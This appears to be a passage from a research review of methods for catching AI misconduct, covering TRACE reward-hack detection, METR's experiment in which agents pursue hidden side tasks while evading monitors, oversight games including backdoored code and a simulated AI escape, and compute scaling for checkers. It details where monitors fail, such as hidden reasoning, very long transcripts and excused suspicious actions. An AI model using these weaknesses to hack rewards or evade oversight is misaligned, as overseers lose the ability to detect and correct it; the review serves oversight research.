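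However, a monitor needs only a transcript, while TRACE has to run the policy repeatedly and needs the reward function and a copy of the policy from before training. Wang and colleagues did not give the monitors equivalent compute, for example by letting them reason at length or by averaging repeated readings. Their result therefore shows that a developer with access to the policy can catch these hacks without a larger monitor, but not that TRACE is a better use of the same compute.

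TRACE scores can also help a developer find an unknown loophole. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished the problems in the high-scoring group. The model identified that these problems all began with a number, although in the printed excerpt it attributed this to textbook numbering. When the researchers grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead, the model did not find the pattern. Comparing responses seems to help ordinary monitors too. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduces a separate dataset of 517 programming transcripts, also named TRACE. On this dataset, GPT-5.2 detected 45% of hacks when it judged transcripts in isolation and 63% when it could compare them with others.

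### Where truncation fails

TRACE measures how early a rewarded answer becomes available, which can be early for reasons other than a loophole. If a policy can solve an easy problem without writing out its reasoning, or guess the answer from a short list, it will score high without cheating. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict the method to tasks that need extended reasoning. They found that policies relied less on their traces when trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles.

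Overthinking can cause the same error on harder problems. Suppose an honest policy finds the answer after 40% of its trace and spends the rest checking it. In the example above, it would earn no reward at the first cut and full reward at the other four, for a score of 0.80, well over the threshold. The policies in the mathematics experiment could write at most 1,024 tokens, which left little room for such checking. Models that routinely check their work over many pages would probably trigger more false alarms, but the experiment does not show how many.

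TRACE and monitors that read the reasoning have opposite weaknesses. An exploit that requires a lot of reasoning earns its reward late, so its TRACE score could be as low as an honest solution's, but the 72B monitor caught this kind of exploit 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the policy briefly wrap up its reasoning instead of forcing an immediate answer, and regard the two methods as complementary. Neither method works without a reasoning trace. In one programming run, the smallest policy learned to skip its reasoning entirely, so the researchers had to leave it out of the comparison.

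*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a reward function by checking whether each forced answer matches the model's own final answer. Shen and colleagues ran a small Qwen2.5 model on 50 school mathematics problems, with and without a hint that stated the answer. Without the hint, the model typically had to complete 73% of its trace before at least four of five forced answers matched its final one, compared with 3% with the hint. The hint remained in the prompt during the interruptions, so an early match shows that the answer was available but doesn't show that the model relied on it. Easy problems sometimes produced early matches with or without the hint. Shen and colleagues also found that the procedure takes a lot of compute, since a single trace can require dozens of forced answers and longer traces require more. They recommend it for audits but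 not yet for live monitoring.

Wang and colleagues have not tried penalising high TRACE scores during training, but they expect that a policy would learn to earn the reward only when it has its full trace, which would let it keep using the loophole with a low score.

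## METR's grid of agents and monitors

In January 2026, METR published early results from an experiment that ranks both monitors and agents by time horizon instead of parameter count. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, the organisation fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success at a software task from how long the task took skilled people. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work unattended.

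### A main task and a side task

METR gave each agent a main task and a side task, and the monitor knew only about the main task. The agent had to finish both without alerting the monitor. METR treats this as a stand-in for misconduct such as sabotage or deliberately underperforming on a test.

The six main tasks come from HCAST, the collection of software tasks behind most of METR's time horizon estimates. The shortest, finding out how many votes were cast in an Austrian election, takes a person about two minutes. The longest is an exercise from a machine learning course, for which METR gives both four hours and eight hours. Three of the six are versions of one task, in which the agent has to get a small language model to reveal a secret.

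Eight of the nine side tasks, such as counting the odd numbers in a list of seven, would take a person three minutes or less. The ninth is a mathematics puzzle that METR expects to take two hours. Some of the tasks are harmless, but a developer would want to know about others, such as installing a software package with a known severe vulnerability.

The monitor received the main task, its instructions and the transcript, and returned a probability that the agent had pursued some other task. METR also ran the agents on the main tasks alone. For each pair of agent and monitor, it set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of these runs. All the monitors therefore have the same nominal false positive rate, which makes their catch rates comparable.

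METR's main measure is the "percent uncaught", the share of runs in which the agent completes the side task and the monitor doesn't flag it:

percent uncaught = share of runs with a successful side task × share of those successes that the monitor misses

This measure combines an agent's skill at the side task with its success at avoiding detection. Suppose one agent completes the side task in 50% of runs and the monitor misses 60% of these, so the agent succeeds undetected in 30% of all runs. Another agent completes it in 95% of runs and the monitor misses 40% of these, so it succeeds undetected in 38%. The second agent scores higher even though the monitor catches it more often. METR therefore published a second version of its results that counts only runs with a successful side task. This also reduces the effect of refusals, which were common for OpenAI's o3-pro on several side tasks. GPT-5,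 the strongest agent, failed the side task in only 9% of runs.

### The three trends

Each cell in METR's grid gives the percent uncaught for one agent and one monitor. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. In the main version, the monitors saw the agents' actions and outputs but not any private reasoning.

Monitors with longer time horizons caught more. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes failed to notice suspicious behaviour that was plainly visible in the transcript. GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run on the clearer and longer side tasks. Most of its misses were on side tasks that an agent can largely work out in its reasoning, leaving little more than a short answer in the transcript. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could be expected to catch these.

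The effects of capability and test-time compute can't be separated in this trend, because the strongest monitors were reasoning models. METR used GPT-5 as a monitor at both medium and high reasoning effort but made no general comparison between the two. The trend may not hold for other kinds of fault, since *The Oversight Gap* (2026) detected no ordering by capability among nine monitors.

Agents with longer time horizons were more likely to complete the side task without being caught. Part of this trend comes from the set-up. Older agents without a private reasoning stage had to do all their thinking in text that the monitor could read, and some of them mentioned the side task there. When METR hid the newer agents' reasoning, the monitor lost this kind of evidence only for those agents. METR acknowledges that this puts the older agents at a disadvantage.

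The third trend avoids this problem because it covers only agents whose reasoning METR hid. Among these, the percent uncaught rose with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's. For example, an agent with a two-hour horizon would go uncaught more often against a monitor with a ten-minute horizon (a ratio of 12) than against one with a one-hour horizon (a ratio of 2). For agents with visible reasoning, METR had less data and found a more complicated picture.

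### What a ratio law would imply

If the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's were all that mattered, doubling both horizons would leave the percent uncaught unchanged. A developer that always used its newest model as both agent and monitor would keep the ratio at 1. If it kept an old monitor while its agents improved, the ratio would grow and more misconduct would go uncaught.

A developer might also prefer a monitor that is always a year older than the agent, perhaps because people know it better. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). At that rate, the agent's time horizon would always be about 7 times the monitor's. The older monitor would miss more than a current one, but the difference would not grow if detection depends only on this ratio. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents this kind of evidence as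 a way to determine which safeguards an AI system needs and how cheaply a developer can provide them.

A correlation with the ratio is weaker than a ratio law, however. Let A be the agent's time horizon and M the monitor's, and suppose that the odds of going uncaught follow a simple formula:

odds = C × Aᵃ / Mᵇ

The constant C sets the overall level, and the exponents a and b measure how much each side gains from a longer horizon. The ratio of the two horizons determines the outcome only if a equals b. If a is larger, the agents gain more from the same improvement, and multiplying both horizons by k multiplies the odds by k to the power (a − b).

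Suppose that a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 (invented values) and that 20% of runs go uncaught today, which is odds of 0.25. If both horizons double ten times, which would take about three and a half years at the rate above, the odds quadruple and 50% of runs go uncaught. But in a grid of today's models, the percentage uncaught would still rise with the ratio, much as it did for METR.

Researchers would need to compare pairs that have the same ratio at very different levels of capability to distinguish these cases. METR's appendix charts pairs whose horizons are within 10% of each other, but METR draws no conclusion from the chart. Such a chart also includes models that monitor themselves. These may be a special case, since Anwar and colleagues argue that self-monitoring removes the information gap.

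The hidden-reasoning agents also covered a narrow range of capability. METR estimated at the time that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, compared with only 8.5 minutes for one version of GPT-4. If the other hidden-reasoning agents were similar, most of the variation in the ratio came from the monitors. The third trend would then largely duplicate the first and provide little evidence about what happens as agents improve.

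The horizon estimates are uncertain. Ten days after publishing the grid, METR released new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% to 214 minutes, and the GPT-4 version's fell by 57% to 3.6 minutes. The ratio between them therefore rose from about 16 to about 59, although neither model had changed. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 is 117 to 480 minutes. The ratio may be impossible to calculate for the most capable models of 2026, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

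The percent uncaught is also noisy. METR typically set the threshold using about 120 innocent runs, so only about six runs determined where the top 5% began. If 6 of 120 runs exceed a threshold, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. When METR ignored this uncertainty in the threshold, its confidence intervals were up to about 10 percentage points wide. When it included the uncertainty, the widest were about 50 points. Some neighbouring cells in the grid may therefore differ only by chance.

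METR's main tasks come from the same collection as most of the tasks used to measure time horizon. A model that does well on these tasks probably also understands transcripts of them well, so time horizon may predict monitoring performance better here than in fields such as medicine or law. METR found no convincing effect of task length on detection, and attributes this to the small number and limited variety of its tasks.

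### How much the reasoning helped

METR reported how much the trace improved detection for two agents, which OpenAI did not do for its test of GPT-4o. METR calculated each monitor's catch rate on runs where the side task succeeded, then averaged the rates across monitors. It has corrected the results twice, and the table gives the figures as of 23 July 2026.

| Agent | Catch rate, reasoning hidden | Catch rate, reasoning visible | Reduction in missed runs |
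|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 52% | 80% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | 21% |

METR's article originally reported a gain of 53 percentage points for GPT-5, from 39% to 92%. A correction within days changed those two figures to 30% and 88%. The current figures give a gain of 28 points. METR did not update the article's opening summary, which still gives a gain of more than 50 points, about twice the current figure.

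METR suggests two possible reasons for the smaller gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The monitors may already have caught Claude so often that there was little room to improve, or its traces may have been less useful because METR had only summaries of them, whereas it had GPT-5's full reasoning. The corrected figures make the first reason less convincing, because monitors that couldn't see the reasoning missed 28% of Claude's runs, which left room for a gain much larger than 6 points. The summaries are a plausible explanation, but METR did not compare full and summarised traces from the same model, and the two agents' runs were not directly comparable.

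The averages give weak monitors as much weight as strong ones, so the best monitors presumably did better than 80% against GPT-5. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI's models to monitor the runs where GPT-5's reasoning was visible. It isn't clear whether the average for hidden reasoning covers the same monitors. If it also includes weaker models from other companies, some of the 28-point difference came from the choice of monitors. Still, the result agrees with OpenAI's finding that the trace helps, and METR obtained it at a fixed false positive rate.

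### Transcripts too long for the monitor

Some of METR's transcripts were too long for the older models' context windows, which limit how much text a model can read at once. When a transcript didn't fit, METR recorded a score of 0, as if the monitor had read it and found it innocent. This happened in 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for DeepSeek R1, and less than 4% for every other monitor.

Most of the failures involved agents with visible reasoning, because the traces made the transcripts longer. Giving a weak monitor more evidence could therefore lower its measured catch rate. When METR kept only the runs that every monitor could process, visible reasoning made the agents easier for all the monitors to catch, although these runs were shorter and probably easier. METR plans to split long transcripts into pieces, which it expects could change the relationship between the horizon ratio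 and detection for agents with visible reasoning.

These failures limit what the grid shows about the effect of monitor capability. If GPT-3.5 Turbo would have caught half of the runs it couldn't read, the failures lowered its catch rate by more than 10 points. That loss comes from its limited context window, which a developer can work around in software, and has little to do with how well it judges what it reads. The failures have a smaller effect in the main version of the grid, where the monitors did not see the reasoning.

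Newer models have much larger context windows, but a monitor may not use all of a transcript well even when it fits. In METR's experiment, GPT-4o failed to notice an agent solving a combinatorics problem halfway through a machine learning task, and such misses were more common when the main task was long. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that even leading models of 2026 miss dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts, though letting them reason more usually helps. Long transcripts can also cause false alarms. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on artificially lengthened records of a bank transfer task. Once the transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave innocent runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones.

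### Suspicious actions that monitors excused

METR's staff also read transcripts and verdicts to find out why monitors failed. All but the weakest monitors generally described the agent's actions accurately, including those unrelated to the main task. Relatively often, a monitor identified such an action but then gave an innocent explanation for it. In one case, GPT-4o identified that the agent had run a program that searches a computer for security weaknesses, but reasoned that this could be part of the main task of obtaining a secret from another model.

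Stronger monitors did this too. In one run that METR thinks a person would probably have found suspicious, GPT-5 at high effort mentioned the agent's unnecessary note-taking but called it benign. GPT-5 did not mention the most suspicious part of the agent's behaviour at either medium or high effort, so the additional reasoning did not help in this case.

GPT-5 gave that run a score of 0.03, below the threshold of 0.12 for this pair. METR set each pair's threshold from the monitor's own scores, so a monitor that gives low scores to everything can still catch the bad runs if it scores them higher than the innocent ones. GPT-5 missed this run because it gave at least one in twenty innocent runs a higher score.

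METR may have encouraged such excuses by telling the monitors not to flag behaviour that the assigned task would be expected to require, even if it involved hacking. In half of the main tasks, the agent had to extract a secret, and many odd actions can pass as attempts to do that. Anwar and colleagues would call these elicitation errors, and METR acknowledges that better prompts might improve its monitors.

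The agents could probably improve as well. METR did not train them for the combination of tasks or search for the instructions that would make them perform best. Most of them behaved quite suspiciously, and only a small minority of runs involved an interesting strategy. Catch rates may therefore be lower against agents that try harder to avoid detection, and higher for monitors with better instructions. METR can't say which effect is larger, so the trends are more useful than the individual catch rates, although improvements on either side could change the trends too.

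### Oversight as a contest between rated players

The question of which side gains more from greater capability had already come up in Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They model oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to defeat it, and they rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the adversary's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

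p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Its win rate depends only on the difference between the ratings, which is equivalent to depending on a ratio because Elo ratings are logarithmic.

These are ratings at a particular game, though, and a model that is more capable in general may not improve equally in both roles. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model one rating as overseer and another as adversary, and compared both with its general rating. For the general rating, they used the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. They propose that a model's rating at a game, E, depends on its general rating, g, in three stages:

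- E = E₁ when g is below g₁, because the model is too weak to play the game properly.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂.
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

The slope α is the number of game points a model gains per general point. In a simple counting game, models went through all three stages, including the plateau once they had found the winning strategy. In the middle stage, the slope is m_G for overseers and m_H for adversaries. A general gain of Δ points on both sides then multiplies the overseer's odds of winning by 10^((m_G − m_H)Δ/400). If the slopes are equal, the odds don't change. If the overseer's slope is 0.5 and the adversary's is 1, a gain of 200 points on both sides lowers the overseer's chance of winning from 50% to 36%.

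Engels and colleagues tested 14 models on four games and found that the slopes differed from game to game.

| Game | The overseer's job | What happened as general ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret killer among the players | Both sides improved, overseers faster |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden flaw | Adversaries improved steeply, overseers very little |
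| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseers improved, adversaries hardly at all |

In three of the four games, greater capability on both sides would favour the overseer. The exception is Backdoor Code, the game closest to reviewing an agent's work. Overseers started with an advantage there, and even the strongest adversaries won barely more than half their games against the weakest overseers. But if the trend continued, adversaries would eventually overtake overseers.

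The slope in Backdoor Code is steep because more capable models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests and failed on an input of their choice. To win, an adversary also had to get its program past the reviewer, but the reviewer was no less likely to detect a working flaw if a stronger model had written it. METR's percent uncaught also combines the ability to complete the side task with the ability to hide it, so its rise with agent capability could come partly from agents being better at the side task.

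Each reviewer in Backdoor Code judged every program five times and took a majority vote, which is a simple use of test-time compute. Since the number of judgments didn't vary, the game doesn't show how repetition affected the results.

Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance of success for a staged approach, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step has a smaller capability gap, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an adversary with the same general rating, both slopes are 1, and the final adversary is 500 general points above the first overseer. A single step then succeeds 15% of the time. Two steps succeed 43% of the time each, or 18% overall. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 16%, because the extra step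 adds more risk of failure than the smaller gaps remove.

With the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points, they estimate overall success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks because a judge guessing at random is right half the time. In a shorter account of the work, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers add that success falls quickly as the gap grows, nearing zero at about 1,000 points.

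These estimates extend well beyond the data. The 14 models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no pair in the experiments was more than 274 points apart. The estimates also assume that the straight parts of the curves continue without a plateau.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are also simplified. The adversaries deceived because they were instructed to, and training might produce a different kind of deception. The flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, and a model that describes an escape in a role-playing game might not be able to carry one out. The percentages are best treated as results for these games only. The more general result is that the balance between overseer and adversary depends on the task, which is a reason to doubt that one ratio of time horizons could predict detection for all kinds of misconduct.

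In all four games, as in METR's experiment with hidden reasoning, the overseer could not see the adversary's private reasoning. Even a very weak monitor can be useful when it has access to that reasoning. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) simulated the sale of a used car whose seller knew of a transmission fault and had instructions not to reveal it. A monitor with only 2 billion parameters read the reasoning of the sellers, some with 235 billion parameters or more, and warned the buyer when it detected deception. Buyers with a monitor walked away more often, but less capable buyers often accepted a bad deal even after a warning. Coffey and colleagues checked the accuracy of a sample of 60 alerts but did not look for deception the monitor had missed, so their experiment gives no catch rate to compare with METR's.

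## Giving checkers of mathematics and code more time to think

METR's strongest monitors were also the ones that reasoned at length, so we can't tell from its grid how much of their success came from test-time compute. Experiments on checking mathematics and code isolate this effect better, because researchers can keep the checker fixed and change only how long it reasons or how often it reads the work. These checkers look mainly for unintentional mistakes, and it is easier to establish whether work contains a mistake than whether it contains misconduct.

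### The same checker at four budgets

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim et al., 2025) uses ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions written by 12 language models. Human annotators marked the first paragraph that contains an error in each solution, if there is one. The checker has to name that paragraph or report that the solution has no error, and it gets no credit for naming the wrong paragraph.

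The checkers were open-weight reasoning models with no special training for the task. Each one worked at four budgets:

- It read the whole solution once.
- It read the whole solution eight times, and the majority verdict counted.
- It judged each paragraph in a separate reading, with the earlier paragraphs as context. The solutions have 7.56 paragraphs on average, so this takes about as many readings as the eight-vote majority.
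- It judged each paragraph eight times by majority vote, which takes about 60 readings.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over the four collections of problems in ProcessBench.

| Checker | One reading | Eight readings | One reading per paragraph | Eight readings per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
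| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Every checker's average score rose with more compute, and reading each paragraph separately helped more than reading the whole solution the same number of times. The three 32-billion-parameter models scored up to 25 points apart with a single reading but within one point of each other with extra compute. The extra compute therefore helped the checker with the lowest single-reading score most, and models of this size may have a common ceiling on this test.

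Extra checking raised average scores but slightly lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on the easiest collection, from 83.9 with one reading to 82.2 with eight and 80.3 with one reading per paragraph. On the hardest collection, its scores under the same three methods were 67.7, 72.5 and 75.0. Each separate verdict adds a chance of a false alarm, and this risk probably outweighs the benefit when a single reading already finds most of the errors. In a related test, Kim and colleagues found that paragraph-by-paragraph checkers accepted fewer wrong solutions than whole-solution checkers but also rejected more correct ones.

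About 60 readings raised the 7B R1-Distill model's score to 73.7, just below the 75.5 that the 32B version reached in one. If all readings are equally long and computation grows in proportion to parameter count, the 7B model used about 13 times as much compute as the 32B model (60 × 7 / 32). A developer with access to both would do better to use the larger model first and then add readings. Kim and colleagues also list a score of 87.9 for a single reading by OpenAI's o1-mini, higher than any of the four open models reached at any budget.

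### Longer reasoning in a single check

A checker can also spend more compute by reasoning for longer within one reading. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this on 200 problems from the hardest ProcessBench collection. When the checker finished, they added a phrase such as "Let's verify again" to make it re-examine its verdict. The untrained checker's score fell once its reasoning exceeded 16,000 tokens.

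Khalifa and colleagues compared the untrained checker with a fine-tuned version of the same model, which they call ThinkPRM. They trained it on 1,000 written checks of mathematics solutions. They kept only checks that agreed with human labels on every step and were not excessively long. ThinkPRM made better use of the additional tokens, and at an equal token budget it scored 7.2 points higher than the untrained checker.

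Untrained checkers often failed because they never reached a usable verdict. Some started solving the problem from scratch, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Checks with the correct verdict were typically shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many of the incorrect ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. Length may not cause the errors, since hard cases probably take longer and also go wrong more often. But simply raising the token limit may just produce more repetition. Missing verdicts may also explain why QwQ-32B-Preview gained over 20 points from eight readings, since a vote can succeed even if several readings produce no answer.

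Khalifa and colleagues also compared longer reasoning with repeated sampling. The checker either made two or four independent checks or used the same number of tokens on one longer check. The two methods performed about equally, with a slight advantage for independent checks in some cases. Once the checker had marked one step as wrong, it became more likely to mark later steps as wrong too. Independent checks may have had the advantage because each one starts without those earlier judgments.

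Checkers can also use compute to run tools. The checker in *GenPRM* (2025) verifies mathematical steps by reasoning about them and by writing and running code. Its performance also improved with more test-time compute.

### The arithmetic of repeated readings

Suppose that a checker gives the correct verdict 70% of the time and reads each solution five times, with independent errors. The majority is correct if at least three readings are:

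10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time. Nine readings would raise this to 90%. Voting lowers accuracy when most readings are wrong. If each reading is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

A checker can also have an overall accuracy of 70% because it always gets the same 70% of cases right and the same 30% wrong. Repeating its readings then leaves the accuracy at 70%. Most real checkers lie between these extremes. Suppose each reading is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the cases and 30% of the time on the rest, which have a feature that usually misleads the checker. The average is still 70%, but the majority verdict of five readings is right only 79% of the time. More readings add very little, and with very many of them the accuracy settles at 80%, because the majority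 is then right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the other.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how often this happens, using published verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. It treated each call as the verdict of one of the eight models, chosen at random. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine reduced the share of wrong answers caught from 49.3% to 46.6% and the share of correct answers rejected from 6.9% to 4.5%. A third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight models, so a majority vote usually approved them too.

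On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call did, and 7% more correct ones. The same voting rule was therefore useful on one set of problems and nearly useless on the other. Iyengar derives the condition that separates the two cases. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a single call accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k calls accepts. Voting makes an accepted answer less likely to be correct exactly when

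Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

On MATH-500, the left side is 1.052 and the right side is 1.026. If half of all answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct drops from 64.7% to 64.1%. The drop is small, but the developer has paid for eight extra calls. The judges were eight different models, so using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either.

In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) asked three open-weight models to check worked solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some solutions were valid but took an unusual route, such as first doubling both sides. Qwen3-14B accepted 94% of the conventional valid solutions but only 16% of the unusual ones. Taking the majority verdict from seven readings raised its acceptance of the unusual solutions to 18%.

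If each reading had an independent 16% chance of being right on every unusual solution, a majority of seven would be right less than 2% of the time. The majority was actually right 18% of the time, which suggests that the readings mostly repeated one another, accepting a few solutions nearly every time and rejecting most nearly every time. Repetition was also more likely because the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's outputs vary, was low.

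For GPT-OSS 20B, voting lowered the accuracy of verdicts on unusual solutions, valid and invalid combined, from 54% to 31%. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers took a separate vote on each question, and for most of the valid unusual solutions the majority answers were that the working was invalid and that it contained no invalid step. A shared blind spot can't fully explain this contradiction.

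Fine-tuning made voting more useful for Qwen3-14B. After training on both conventional and unusual solutions, the model accepted 57.5% of the valid unusual ones in a single reading and 73% by majority vote over seven readings. Voting also raised the model's accuracy at locating the first error in unusual solutions from 45% to 82%. These gains are consistent with how voting works, since it amplifies whichever verdict most readings give, and training had made the correct verdict the more common one.

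### Looking for errors and confirming them separately

Repeated readings of a whole proof give the checker the same broad task each time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, divide the task in two, on the theory that it is easier to judge whether a suspected error is real than to find one. Their method, OSVerify, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the proof in half and then splits each half again, which gives up to seven pieces of different sizes, including the whole.
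2. For each piece, the model looks for possible errors with the full proof still in view. It can report as many as it likes, including doubtful ones.
3. A second prompt presents one suspected error at a time and asks whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The model answers this 16 times.
4. The share of these answers that confirm the error is its score, and the proof's score is the highest among its suspected errors. The software rejects the proof if this exceeds a threshold.

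Nie and colleagues compared methods by the share of invalid proofs each caught while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The table gives results for one model, gpt-oss-120b, on university competition problems (Putnam100) and research problems (FirstProof-Eval).

| Method | Invalid proofs caught, competition | Invalid proofs caught, research |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0% | 0% |
| Reject if any of 16 readings rejects | 0% | 0% |
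| Reject if all 16 readings reject | 19.7% | 29.8% |
| Reject above the best threshold of 16 votes | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training for step 3 | 89.6% | 62.3% |

A zero means that the method would have rejected more than the allowed 5% of valid proofs. Rejecting a proof when any one of 16 readings votes against it exceeds this limit because false alarms add up across readings, as they do across the pieces of a long transcript.

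OSVerify uses more tokens than 16 votes, so Nie and colleagues also compared the methods using equal numbers of tokens. With about 128,000 tokens per competition proof, voting caught 41.4% of invalid proofs and OSVerify caught 86.2%. In most of their tests, voting improved very little after a few dozen readings. They chose the thresholds on the same proofs that they used for testing, which inflates the results for all the methods, and OSVerify's result on the competition problems varied considerably between resamplings. But the difference is large, and it also appeared with a second model, gpt-5-mini.

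On the competition problems, changing how the checker used its compute raised the catch rate more than changing the model. At 16 votes, switching from gpt-oss-120b to gpt-5-mini raised the rate from 38.4% to 58.1%. Keeping gpt-oss-120b and switching to OSVerify raised it to 70.4%.

OSVerify's performance also levels off. Splitting the proof more than twice added little, especially for short proofs. The value of more votes in the confirmation step depended on how many false rejections were allowed. With a limit of 10%, the catch rate soon stopped rising as votes were added. With a limit of zero, going from 10 votes to 30 raised gpt-oss-120b's catch rate on research problems from 38.7% to 56.5%. When no false rejections are allowed, a single valid proof with an unluckily high score can force the threshold up, so estimating each score precisely matters more.

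Nie and colleagues also used the method, with stronger models, on current research papers. In a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, it found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Those rounds used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, two of the strongest models of 2026. This is one case without a controlled comparison, but it shows that a mistake can survive repeated reading by very capable models.

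### The cost of checking and the cost of producing

If checking work costs much less than producing it, a developer can afford to check everything. OpenAI's code reviewer offers some evidence. It comments on proposed changes to a code base, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that OpenAI runs it on every change its engineers propose. (OpenAI also published a study of monitorability in December 2025, on which this reference does not draw.)

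The researchers collected bugs that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed, then measured how many of them GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the tokens that a model had used to write the code. Giving it more tokens mostly reduced false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues explain that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a few well-chosen tests.

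The test probably overstates the catch rate, however, because every bug in it was one that an automated reviewer had already found. It also can't show whether a reviewer with more time would find new bugs, since it included only bugs confirmed in advance. The reviewer found fewer of the known bugs in code written by a model than in code written by people, and cutting its budget lowered the catch rate more on the model's code. A monitor of AI agents reads mostly model-written work, so it may need the larger budget.

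Fewer false alarms can justify the cost of a larger budget even if the catch rate stays the same. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment as follows:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, reading a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making only if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. OpenAI chose a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for more reliable comments, because engineers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong.

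The reviewer's access to information matters as well as its reasoning budget. GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole code base and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. A small token budget with the right tools may therefore work better than a large one without them, although the post doesn't compare the two using equal compute.

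Checking sometimes takes a lot of compute. One failed test is enough to show that a piece of work is wrong, but to approve it, a checker has to look everywhere an error could be. On a third set of mathematics problems, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution, nearly half of them to confirm suspected errors. Nie and colleagues don't report how much compute it took to produce the solutions, so their work gives no ratio to compare with OpenAI's.

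Researchers have also asked whether a fixed amount of compute is better used to check answers or to generate more candidates. Kim and colleagues averaged results over seven sets of problems in mathematics, code and science. When a 32B reasoning model picked the best of 8 answers, its choice was correct 51.1% of the time. A 72B checker that scored answers without reasoning was correct 50.6% of the time when picking from 64. Checking a few answers carefully thus did at least as well as checking many quickly, with similar or less total compute.

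Iyengar's results show that this has limits. He assumed that a judge's verdict costs as much as a new answer. Using nine verdicts per answer gave results 1.7 points below the best possible division of the budget on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA, partly because it left less money for producing answers. Using only one verdict per answer gave results 0.1 points below the best division on MATH-500 and 2.6 points below it on GPQA. A developer who monitors an agent has to decide instead which sessions deserve a second reading, because the agent has already done the work and generating more of it doesn't make the first attempt safe.

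### From honest mistakes to misconduct

Some of these results should carry over to detecting misconduct. A bug that a model plants on purpose can look exactly like one it writes by accident, and a reviewer can catch either without knowing which it is. Repeated checks should also average out occasional lapses of attention, whatever the checker is looking for. GPT-4o missed a combinatorics problem in the middle of one of METR's long transcripts, which looks like such a lapse. It might have caught the problem on a second reading or by reading the transcript in pieces.

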